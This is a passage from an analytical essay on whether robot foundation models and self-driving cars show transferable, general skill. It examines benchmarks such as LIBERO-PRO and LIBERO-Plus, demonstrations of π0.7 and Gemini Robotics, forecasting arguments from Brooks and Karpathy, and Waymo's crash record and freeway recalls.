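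XLand is still much better evidence of transfer than DQN, because a narrow agent would have had little chance of playing capture the flag without practice. But the person who posted the announcement predicted that two more papers of this kind, with more computing power, would produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents that pursue goals. Instead, the broad agents of 2026 and the most capable robot models grew out of language models.

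### How a vision-language-action model learns

Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, builds vision-language-action models for many kinds of robot. Its *π0.7* model, released in April 2026, shows how they work (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It is built on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights that had already learned to interpret images and text from the internet. A smaller attached network of 860 million weights, called the action expert, takes the larger network's internal activity as input and produces a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out part of the sequence and takes new pictures, which the model uses to produce the next sequence.

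The training data consists mostly of recordings of robots at work. Each example pairs what the cameras and joint sensors registered with the movements that came next. Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize

E[log π_θ(a | o, C)],

the average log-probability that the model gives to the recorded movements a, given the recent observations o and the accompanying context C. So the model learns by imitation. There are often several good ways to do something. If half the recordings go around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learned the average would knock the cup over. The action expert avoids this by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step into one complete trajectory, which can go left or right.

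In earlier models the context C was only a short instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". Ai and colleagues added a description of the next step, pictures of what the scene should look like shortly afterward, and notes about the recording. People rated each recording's quality from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes in it. These labels let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because an operator can later ask for fast work of quality 5 with no mistakes. While the robot is working, a separate model with 14 billion weights, trained on web images and videos, generates the pictures of the desired scene.

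Imitation raises the same worry as Breakout. The model might learn only to move the arm forward and to the left in the training kitchen, rather than to look for the cup and reach for it.

### Moving the salad dressing

Researchers could not tell the two apart using LIBERO, the most widely used simulated test of these models. Its test tasks have the same instructions, objects and surroundings as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a version with larger changes. They altered the color, texture or size of objects, moved the objects, reworded the instructions, changed the background and lighting, or set a different task using familiar objects and actions. They tested OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task.

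Such models succeed more than 90% of the time on ordinary LIBERO. The new study's headline result, a collapse to 0%, holds for only some changes to the test. Success fell to nearly zero when the objects were moved or the task changed. The models did better, though unevenly, when the objects' looks, the wording or the surroundings changed. Even with the objects moved, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, where OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

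Zhou and colleagues diagnosed the failure by altering a task in which a robot puts a bottle of salad dressing into a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where it used to be. Replacing the instruction with random letters made almost no difference, and the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but consistently failed when told to do one and then the other.

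Most of the scores look like those of a robot that replayed its training movements, which would fail whenever the objects moved or the task changed. A robot that located the bottle before reaching for it would usually do much better, so the scores are strong evidence of memorization. But these models had received additional training on LIBERO, which is small and repetitive. π0.5 might have been more flexible before that training, so the result may partly reflect training on the benchmark.

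### Seven ways to change a kitchen

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the changes more finely, into seven kinds, and tested ten models. Their benchmark has 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
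| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |

The better models still perform well when the tabletop or lighting changes, but poorly when the geometry does. If the camera or the arm starts in a different position, the same image no longer corresponds to the same correct movement. The standard score also does not reliably show which model is more adaptable. π0 scores almost nine points higher than the related model π0-fast on the unchanged tasks, but averages about 56% over the seven changes, compared with 63% for π0-fast.

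The layout and wording scores are less encouraging than they look. The layout score averages two kinds of change. Many models ignored added distracting objects, but moving the target hurt their performance badly. The wording score is high partly because some models ignored the instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to do the original task.

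Several models withstand changes in lighting because they also have a camera on the robot's wrist, which sees the object from close up whatever the room looks like. With the main camera blacked out, three of them still succeeded in between 43% and 67% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, they almost never did. This suggests that these models do use visual input, at least for the last few centimeters of the reach.

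### Better scores in 2026

*MemoryVLA++* (Shi, Li and colleagues, June 2026) adds a world model and a memory of recent observations to a vision-language-action model. The resulting model scored much higher than most of the models above, succeeding on 98.4% of LIBERO tasks and 82.7% of LIBERO-Plus tasks. That is a large improvement on π0, but a simple average of OpenVLA-OFT's seven scores was already about 73%.

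Such a score has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to find objects wherever the camera is, or its training data may have included moved cameras and dim lamps. Anyone can now produce such data, because the code that makes the seven kinds of change is public. Training on it would make a model more useful, but the model might still do no better on an eighth kind of change. It isn't obvious why a memory and a world model would help with a moved camera in particular, so the base model or the training data may account for much of the score. On real robots, the memory and world model helped mainly with the tasks they were designed for. They raised scores by 26 points on tasks that need memory and 28 on tasks that need prediction, but by only 9 on ordinary handling. The simplest way to tell which explanation is right would be to train a model on six of the seven changes and test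 it on the other one.

Progress on LIBERO-PRO has been slower. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested swapping the objects' positions and naming a different object in the instruction, the two changes that make simple replay fail. OpenVLA and π0 still scored 0%. π0.5 averaged 11% across the two, but succeeded at most 1% of the time when the instruction named a different object. Their own best model reached 27%.

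Xu and colleagues also explain why robots ignore what people tell them. A recording may contain hundreds of pictures, each with its own movement, but the whole recording has only one instruction. If people always asked for the same thing in a given scene, the picture alone predicts the movement, and the model loses nothing by ignoring the words. Their remedy divides the problem in two:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

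The probability of a movement, given a picture and an instruction, is proportional to how plausible the movement is in that scene times how well the instruction fits it. The action expert is therefore trained first without instructions, to learn which movements make sense, and only then with language, to choose among them.

This worked much better on a second test, in which layouts, cameras and instructions all varied. The model put familiar objects into containers 98% of the time and unfamiliar ones 84% of the time. With unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar environment, it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 16% for π0. Memorized movements would be nearly useless there, so the model did transfer what it learned, but only for one skill, picking something up and putting it down.

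### An air fryer and an unfamiliar arm

Developers of the largest robot models say they have overcome this limitation. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms where no robot had collected training data. It also made espresso and folded laundry about as well as specialized models that Physical Intelligence had improved by trial and error for each job, which counters the complaint that a generalist robot must be worse at everything.

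The most discussed demonstration was a robot cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Physical Intelligence counts this as a new task because the model had to combine skills in a way it had not practiced. But parts of the task were familiar. Opening a drawer and putting an object into it are among the most common things robots learn, and the model had also trained on web data and videos of people. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded 5% of the time without instructions for the individual steps, and 95% of the time when a person guided it. It could not make toast from a single command, but could if someone talked it through the stages.

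The robot's movements carried over well, since it could follow each instruction with an appliance it had hardly encountered. The gap between 5% and 95% reflects its inability to work out what to do with the appliance. The guide could do that because people know what air fryers are for. Ai and colleagues can use a record of the coaching to train a planning model that then gives the instructions itself, but by that point the task is no longer new. A general language model might take over the guide's job, as in the kitchen experiment with Astra, but the physical skill and the general knowledge would then come from different systems.

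The Decoder's *physical intelligence shows robot model with llm like generalization flaws included* reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although Physical Intelligence had collected folding data only on other robots. People experienced in operating robots remotely did about as well on their first tries with these arms. A model that had only memorized joint movements would almost certainly have failed, because the same joint angles put the hand in a different place on a different arm. The 80% success rate is therefore good evidence that the model had learned something about folding that doesn't depend on one machine, though it had already learned a great deal about folding from other robots.

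Exame adds that such claims have no widely accepted standard tests, and that the company compared π0.7 mainly with its own earlier models. This makes it hard to say how much better π0.7 is than other developers' models.

Physical Intelligence's product is more modest than the demonstrations. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload recordings from their own robots and adapt the company's models to each application. The selling point is that a pretrained model needs much less data than one trained from scratch. Learning faster is also a form of transfer, and for most factories it is the useful kind. The customers' recordings still make a big difference. In one case, the company found that adding data from the robot maker Weave to the earlier stage of training halved human interventions. At another customer's site, a robot packed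 orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy.

### What a few hours of practice can do

Robots now cope fairly well with changes in how things look, but they still have a lot of trouble when they have to move differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports scores for a 2025 model, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The model scored 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 when instructions were worded in new ways, and 0.70 on new tasks. Its lowest score was 0.54, when the robot had to adapt its movements or produce new ones. LIBERO-Plus had found much the same pattern in other models.

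The July 2026 generation included a model small enough to run on the robot itself. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that this model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports how well that works on two robots that it had not encountered before this final stage of training:

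| Robot | Earlier model, least to most practice | New model, least to most practice |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% to 6.7% | 6.7% to 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% to 33.3% | 24.4% to 75.6% |

This comes close to the right test of transfer, because both models practiced on the same new robots and one learned much faster. It would be a cleaner test if the models had differed only in their earlier training. The number of attempts may also have been small, since each reported percentage could come from as few as 15 attempts on the SO101 and 45 on the Dexmate. With only 15 attempts, the true success rate behind the 53.3% could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. Even so, the earlier model made almost no progress on the SO101, and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

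Google DeepMind is less consistent about new tasks. Its product page, *Gemini Robotics 2*, advertises that the full-sized model can complete tasks it has never trained on. The document for the small model, published the same month, lists limited ability to generalize to tasks outside its training as a known weakness. Both statements may be accurate, since the models differ in size.

The full-sized model's success rates show how hard it is to predict one skill from another. With simple two-fingered grippers, it succeeded at 89.6% of precise insertions but only 74.2% of general pick-and-place attempts, which are supposedly easier (Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*). With a five-fingered hand, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time (Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2*). People hardly notice the difference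 between these two tasks, but they are separate problems for the robot because a bulb being unscrewed is already lined up with its socket.

### Ninety-six percent in a factory

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, its most capable robot model so far. The announcement described a pilot at two working Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them on trays in the order each car required. It succeeded 96% of the time.

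This is impressive engineering, and unlike most robot demonstrations it took place on real production lines, but it is limited evidence of transfer. Apptronik's chief executive said that the models improved greatly during a few weeks of extra training and performed almost as well in the factory as in the laboratory. So the robot was doing a familiar job in a new plant, and a high score after weeks of practice on one job is only weak evidence of a general method. Infobae also doesn't give the number of attempts. If the robot had succeeded in 24 of 25, its true success rate might be as low as 80%, whereas 960 of 1,000 would put it very close to 96%.

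DeepMind also tried the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Success rates were between 30% and 100% higher than those of earlier versions, depending on the task. A 100% gain means the success rate doubled, so a robot that used to succeed one time in three would still fail one time in three. Two hundred tasks are much better evidence of breadth than one factory, but the evidence would be stronger if DeepMind had separated the tasks the model had practiced from those it had not.

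Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, said developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Her colleague Kanishka Rao expected the last 4% in the factory to be difficult. If Parada is right, customers who need 99.9% will push engineers toward narrow training, and the most reliable robots will be among the least informative about general AI.

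In *The jagged frontier gets a body* (2026), Asséo and François Candelon expect robots to handle assembly-line work within three years, restock shelves within five and give general help at home within 10 to 15. Both men invest in technology, and Asséo helps sell robots in Europe, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of homes. They put homes last because no two are alike and objects are never where they should be. Their best example of uneven skill is the robot Tiangong Ultra, which ran 100 meters in Beijing in August 2026 in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, but could not stop and crashed into the barrier behind the finish line.

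### How far the skills have traveled

Robots can now use a practiced skill in rooms with unfamiliar lighting, furniture and objects, and the best models can transfer it to a different robot. This is evidence against the strongest version of the narrow-skill view, that a trained robot only repeats movements in the place where it learned them. That view was nearly true of several models in 2025, but it isn't true of π0.7 or of V-JEPA 2, which worked in two laboratories where it had not been trained.

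Agents can combine familiar skills to do a new task when a person supplies the steps, but they rarely manage it otherwise. None of these results shows a robot inventing a new kind of movement on its own when the old ones fail, as an animal with an injured paw does. XLand's agents came closest by experimenting with objects until something worked, but they did this in a simulated world whose physics never changed.

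None of these experiments shows that physical skill makes a system better at non-physical tasks, which is the kind of transfer billswift's prediction about the driverless car depends on. Nearly all of the transfer has gone the other way, from language and images to physical skill. π0.7 interprets instructions using a model trained on web text and images, and its pictures of the desired scene come from an image generator. Both make it better at physical tasks. Nobody has shown that learning to fold shirts makes the language model better at planning a trip or solving an equation.

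There is even some evidence that learning to act can damage what a model already knows. This can happen when engineers attach a new action expert to a language model and train the two together, because learning signals from the action expert also change the language model. In π0.7, Ai and colleagues block those signals from reaching the language model, a technique called knowledge insulation. If learning to act were a reliable way to build general intelligence, engineers would probably let the signals through.

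Learning to move does not have to damage a system's general knowledge. Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the action expert starting from random weights and learning from unbalanced data. After they trained the action expert separately, letting its training signals reach the rest of the model raised the robot's average score on LIBERO-PRO from 19% to 27%.

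## What self-driving cars show about general intelligence

Driverless cars now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but nobody has turned one into an AGI in the way billswift expected. People now cite these cars mostly as a reason to doubt that AGI is near. They point to how long driving has taken, and ask how machines could soon match people at nearly everything when they still can't match human drivers everywhere.

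### Driving as a lower bound

In a May 2019 blog post called *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Rodney Brooks argued that AGI is at least as far off as full self-driving. He reasoned that an AGI with human-level capabilities could surely drive a car, while a car that drives itself doesn't need general intelligence. He therefore treated self-driving as a lower bound on AGI, and a very low one. Brooks was responding to Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project and was then running the startup Aurora. Urmson expected driverless cars to join the traffic slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years", which by Brooks's argument would put AGI at least decades away.

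Many readers replied about other things, such as Tesla's data or beacons in the road, and Brooks kept telling them that this was beside the point. His argument, he explained, was only that one set of abilities contains the other. In dates, it comes to

T(AGI) ≥ T(driving) ≥ 2019 + 30 = 2049.

One survey had put AGI at around 2050, which by this reckoning was close to the earliest possible date. Brooks had guessed 2200, and had since moved his guess to 2300.

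The first inequality is true by definition if AGI has to be able to drive. It can be false under a definition like Google DeepMind's, which leaves out physical tasks. A system could meet that definition but be too slow to drive, as GPT-6 Astra would be if it took 18 seconds over each decision. But Brooks was writing about human-level capabilities, and most people would expect those to include driving, which an ordinary 17-year-old can learn.

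So the argument depends on the date for self-driving cars, and Urmson's remark doesn't support that date well. A commenter quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, then a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. Brooks answered that Urmson clearly meant Level 5. On SAE International's standard scale of automation, a Level 5 car can drive without human input under all conditions, while a Level 4 car can do so only under certain conditions. Still, the quoted words are about how long the cars will take to spread. Replacing a country's vehicles would take decades even if the first driverless one were perfect, and AGI could arrive in the meantime.

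Urmson's forecast assumed that engineers would keep improving cars in the usual way. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 also expects a machine that can drive by then, so they will reject the forecast. The inequality shows that "AGI is near" and "full self-driving is far" are inconsistent, but not which belief to give up.

Brooks's more specific predictions have held up well. When he wrote, every experimental deployment in the world had a safety person on board, and he predicted that there would not be tens of thousands of cars without one by 2021. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but when it recalled its robotaxis in November 2026, it had only about 4,500 of them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body, stated in July 2026 that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often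 than people*, 2026).

### The missing robotaxis

In December 2023, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum with the same intuition asked how likely it was that Level 5 self-driving would still not exist in 2023 if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035. The user thought that driving needs much less sophistication than AGI, so AI should master it fairly early as it progresses from playing video games to doing almost everything. Yet no company had reached Level 5, and every project still kept a person in the driver's seat or available to help remotely.

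This improves on Brooks's argument because it relies on a likelihood ratio instead of a date for self-driving. For example, a reader might give AGI by 2035 a probability of 30%, and think that Level 5 driving had a 97% chance of being missing in 2023 if AGI arrives after 2035 and a 30% chance if it arrives by then. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.31, and the absence of Level 5 lowers the probability of AGI by 2035 from 30% to 12%. If the reader instead thinks Level 5 had an 80% chance of being missing with AGI arriving by 2035, the ratio is 0.82 and the probability falls only to 26%.

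One reply gave a good reason to prefer the higher number, which is that 12 years is a long time in AI. In December 2011 neural networks were a neglected area, and one with ten layers would have seemed remarkably deep. Another reply was that anybody familiar with generative AI already knew how unreliable it was. A reader who had already accounted for that unreliability should not lower the estimate again on learning that unreliable software can't drive everywhere.

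Self-driving cars may also lag for reasons specific to cars. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised several in an October 2025 interview with the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). A car has to react almost at once, which limits the size of the network it can use. Patel guessed at tens of millions of weights, a small fraction of the number in a robot model like π0.7. Adding another driver also means building another car full of equipment, whereas another copy of a language model costs little. Karpathy broadly agreed. In his view, Waymo got an early start by putting many sensors on its cars, but this made the service uneconomical, and he thought Tesla's approach would be easier to expand. Slow progress may also reflect the design of the software rather than the limits of machine learning, if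 engineers build separate programs for seeing, predicting and planning and then connect them by hand.

All of these explanations make the absence of robotaxis more likely in a world where AGI is close, so they bring the ratio nearer to 1. They are reasonable, but having so many is dangerous because if a person can explain the absence of Level 5 in any year, whatever else AI is doing, evidence from driving can no longer contradict their view.

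Patel also suggested that much of the work on self-driving cars had gone into reliable perception and some common sense, such as understanding a person who waves traffic down a side road, and that language models that can interpret images now supply a good deal of this. If so, bringing AI into a new line of work might be more like moving a finished driverless car to another city than developing one from nothing. Karpathy doubted this, saying that these models still have many gaps and that nobody knows how much they provide without extra work.

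### A tenth of a brain

Another dispute in 2023 concerned computing power. A long essay had put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, partly because AI would need about as much computation as a brain, which it estimated at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. It gave a 60% chance that suitable algorithms would exist by 2043 and a 20% chance that they would need only 10¹⁷ operations a second, a thousandth of the lower estimate. A critic multiplied the two and got a 12% chance that machines would do a brain's work with that much computation by 2043.

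The critic then applied the estimate to driving. Perception, prediction, planning and control are much of what brains are good at, so suppose that driving takes a tenth of a brain:

0.1 × 10¹⁷ = 10¹⁶ operations a second.

The computers in self-driving cars managed about 10¹⁴, a hundredth of that. If even the optimistic figure of 10¹⁷ was probably too low, driving should have been close to impossible for such a car, however much data its makers collected. But cars were already driving themselves, including in San Francisco, where one of the essay's writers regularly rode in them.

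The critic also objected that the essay used the difficulty of self-driving as evidence that algorithms were inadequate, while holding that computers were far too weak. Either problem alone would explain why driving was hard. Someone who is sure that cars lack 99% of the computing power they need learns almost nothing about algorithms when the cars struggle.

The essayist called this an excellent argument but did not change position. The cars still learned slowly, and did badly in crowded parking lots, in heavy snow, on unmapped routes, and when a firefighter beside a burning car waved them in some direction. Learning faster and handling these situations might take far more computation than ordinary driving. The essayist said the estimate for early AGI was meant to be very wide. A similarly wide estimate for driving might run from 10¹⁴ to 10²³, which barely includes what the cars had. The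 essayist suggested that brittle driving might take 0.1% of a brain and robust driving 10%.

Those percentages support the critic's argument more than the essayist's. A thousandth of 10¹⁷ is 10¹⁴, which is what the cars had, so the suggestion fits a brain of 10¹⁷, a size the essay considered unlikely to be enough. With the essay's main estimate of 10²⁰, even brittle driving should have needed 10¹⁷, a thousand times what the cars had. The reply works only with the essay's very wide range, which is too wide to support much confidence about 2043.

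The critic's weakest number is the figure of one tenth. By some counts, about half of the brain takes part in vision, but machines became good at recognizing images without coming close to half of general intelligence. Animals with tiny brains can walk. The share of a brain that is active during a task is a poor guide to the share the task needs, since a brain uses whatever it has. The critic also conceded that the essay never gave the share of a brain that driving takes.

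A car may get by with 10¹⁴ operations a second only because its makers used an enormous amount of computation beforehand to train it on millions of real miles and billions of simulated ones. A system that could drive with the same onboard computer after a hundred miles of practice would be much stronger evidence that AGI is possible with little computation.

### The march of nines

Engineers were demonstrating self-driving vehicles by the 1980s. Karpathy mentions a Carnegie Mellon University truck that drove itself in 1986, and Brooks was in the audience in 1987 when the engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself on a German autobahn at 90 kilometers an hour. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo took Karpathy for a faultless ride around Palo Alto, and Karpathy thought the product was very close.

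Karpathy now explains the delay as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, which is enough for a good demonstration. 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. In his experience every nine takes about the same amount of work, so the total work is roughly proportional to log₁₀(1/f), where f is the fraction of attempts that fail. But the visible benefit of each nine shrinks. Going from one nine to two prevents nine failures in every hundred attempts, while going from four to five prevents nine in every hundred thousand.

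Two other figures allow a rough estimate of how long self-driving cars might take to match human reliability. In 2019, according to Brooks, Uber was trying to reach the point where its safety drivers had to intervene only once every 13 miles, and was far from it. Patel puts the human rate at one mistake in 400,000 miles. The second figure is about 31,000 times the first, or four and a half nines. Karpathy thinks that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. At that pace, four and a half would take between 7.5 and 11 years. The estimate is crude, because an intervention isn't the same as a crash and Karpathy wasn't sure of his count, but it shows that people can be disappointed for about a decade even when work proceeds steadily at an ordinary pace.

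Slow progress in driving is weak evidence that AGI is far away, because it shows that high reliability is hard to achieve, and reliability matters a lot for some jobs and very little for others. A mathematician can let a system fail a thousand times if a proof checker identifies the one success, as happened with AlphaProof, but a car on a busy road can't discard its failures and try again.

Karpathy is more pessimistic. He argues that serious software resembles driving in this respect, because one mistake can expose millions of people's private data. In 2025 he expected AGI to take another decade, partly because of his years at Tesla. He has a fair point about when companies will trust AI with such work, but a system could have the abilities of AGI for years before it earned that trust, just as a newly qualified surgeon has general intelligence before anyone lets them operate alone.

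The pattern is some evidence about the cars themselves. Karpathy describes a product meeting "different pockets of behavior that need patching". A driver who understood why a road might be closed would handle many of those pockets at once, including ones no engineer had thought of. If each additional nine of reliability takes as much work as the one before, that kind of understanding probably isn't helping the cars much.

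### The teenager and the fleet

People who doubt that self-driving cars are intelligent often compare them with teenagers. A teenager who practices for 50 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 1,500 miles before taking the test. Waymo's cars had driven about 180,000 times as far, 271.3 million miles, without a driver by June 2026. The company estimates that this is more than 300 lifetimes of human driving (Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026)).

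The essayist who doubted AGI by 2043 emphasized the difference between learning Go and learning to drive. Programs that learn Go by playing themselves have a perfect simulation of the game, and the computer can tell at no cost who has won. Driving has neither advantage. Simulated streets are imperfect, so companies have to send out real cars and pay test drivers and labelers to judge their driving. The most direct signal is a collision, which is even more expensive. The essayist thought early AGI might face the same bottleneck in many jobs and would then learn them no faster than people do. The essayist also imagined training a person and a machine on the route from A to B until the machine was the better driver, and expected the person to be far ahead on a new route from C to D.

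The obvious objection is that the teenager has a head start of at least sixteen years. Before the first lesson, a learner already knows that a child may follow a ball into the street. Evolution also contributes to the head start. Karpathy's example is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth and can't have learned this by trial and error. He regards training language models on internet text as a crude substitute for evolution.

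Patel questioned the comparison. Human DNA holds only about three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify the brain's connections, so evolution must have passed on mainly a way of learning rather than knowledge. Engineers can give a car something like a teenager's knowledge by first training its network on video and text. But if the teenager's advantage is mostly a better way of learning, more data won't supply it, and AGI may need it too.

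The mileage figures exaggerate the gap. Waymo's cars drove those 271 million miles after the company considered them good enough to go without a driver, and its standard was much higher than a teenager's. A fair comparison would count the miles, including simulated ones, that a system needs to drive as well as a new license holder. That number would surely still be far more than 1,500. A method that learned quickly from general knowledge would be unlikely to need so many, so this is good evidence that the cars don't use such a method. It is weaker evidence about what other methods can do, since Google DeepMind's small robot model adapted to new robots with very little practice.

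Inefficient learning hardly matters to a taxi company like Waymo, because it can copy what one car learns to thousands of others, which isn't possible with a teenager's experience.

### Two hundred and seventy-one million miles

Waymo publishes its crash record and compares it with that of human drivers in the same places. Through June 2026, its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. In total, the cars had about 180 of these crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The cars also had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or a death.

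To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the counties where the service runs. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, they give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also count the vehicles in crashes rather than the crashes themselves, because a typical crash in the human data involves two human drivers, while a typical Waymo crash involves only one Waymo.

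Finally, they raise the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. This correction comes from national data and may be wrong for particular cities. Even without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Other limitations are harder to correct. The benchmark can't be adjusted for the time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

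In an independent study, IIHS researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

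Automatic emergency braking can't fully explain Waymo's advantage over average drivers. It is best known for stopping a car from running into the one ahead, yet Waymo's advantage is smallest in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. At intersections, Waymo had 15 against an expected 404. Infobae reports that some critics think the comparison mainly shows how well such braking works, and they object that average drivers may be distracted or in old cars. They are right that a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that nobody records how many miles such people drive.

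Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, criticizes totals like these for a different reason: they play down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams. His criticism matters more for the question of general intelligence, because an average over 271 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. A car can have an excellent average and still handle rare situations in ways that no person would.

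### Closed lanes

When Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Most freeway driving is staying in a lane. The difficulty is in the long tail, the many rare situations that together cause most of a mature system's remaining failures.

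In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into construction zones in Arizona and California. One couple said their car had sped up at the lights and signs, with the police behind it (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to change their software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

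Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but kept testing with specialists behind the wheel.

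Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes since 1 October, more than the two cases the department cited. Three of them happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating rules to keep cars away from closures. Nobody was hurt in any of the 11. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, but roadworks can change a road overnight. The car then has to detect that the map is out of date and work out the new layout from cones, barriers and workers' gestures.

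Other recalls from the past year show that the cars sometimes respond wrongly even when they detect a problem. On faster roads, they might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Some stopped correctly for a school bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Waymo updated the software to prevent this, but most of the violations federal investigators are now examining happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

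The same article describes a collision that resembles Harnad's example of the program and the telephone. A Waymo was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The article doesn't explain what the software did next, but Waymo responded with a separate recall to improve how its cars obey people directing traffic. A human driver would assume the officer was still there and the directions still applied.

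### Weighing the city record against the freeway ban

In the earlier example of the imaginary car, the hypothesis that these cars run on a general learning method started with a probability of 10%. The table applies the same calculation to Waymo. The probabilities are again only illustrative, and the last row treats the two observations as independent.

| Observation | Probability if the method is general | Probability if it is narrow | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
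|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer injury crashes on mapped city streets | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 | about 13% |
| Repeated entries into construction zones after a fix | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | about 5% |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.57 | about 6% |

The record of 271 million miles driven in cities is weak evidence of progress toward general AI. The cars are almost certainly safer than the average driver on those streets, but careful mapping, good sensors and years of patching could have achieved that without a general method. Remote staff, who can assist the cars in uncertain situations, may also deserve some of the credit. Karpathy suspects that they do more than passengers realize, although he says he doesn't know how Waymo's system works.

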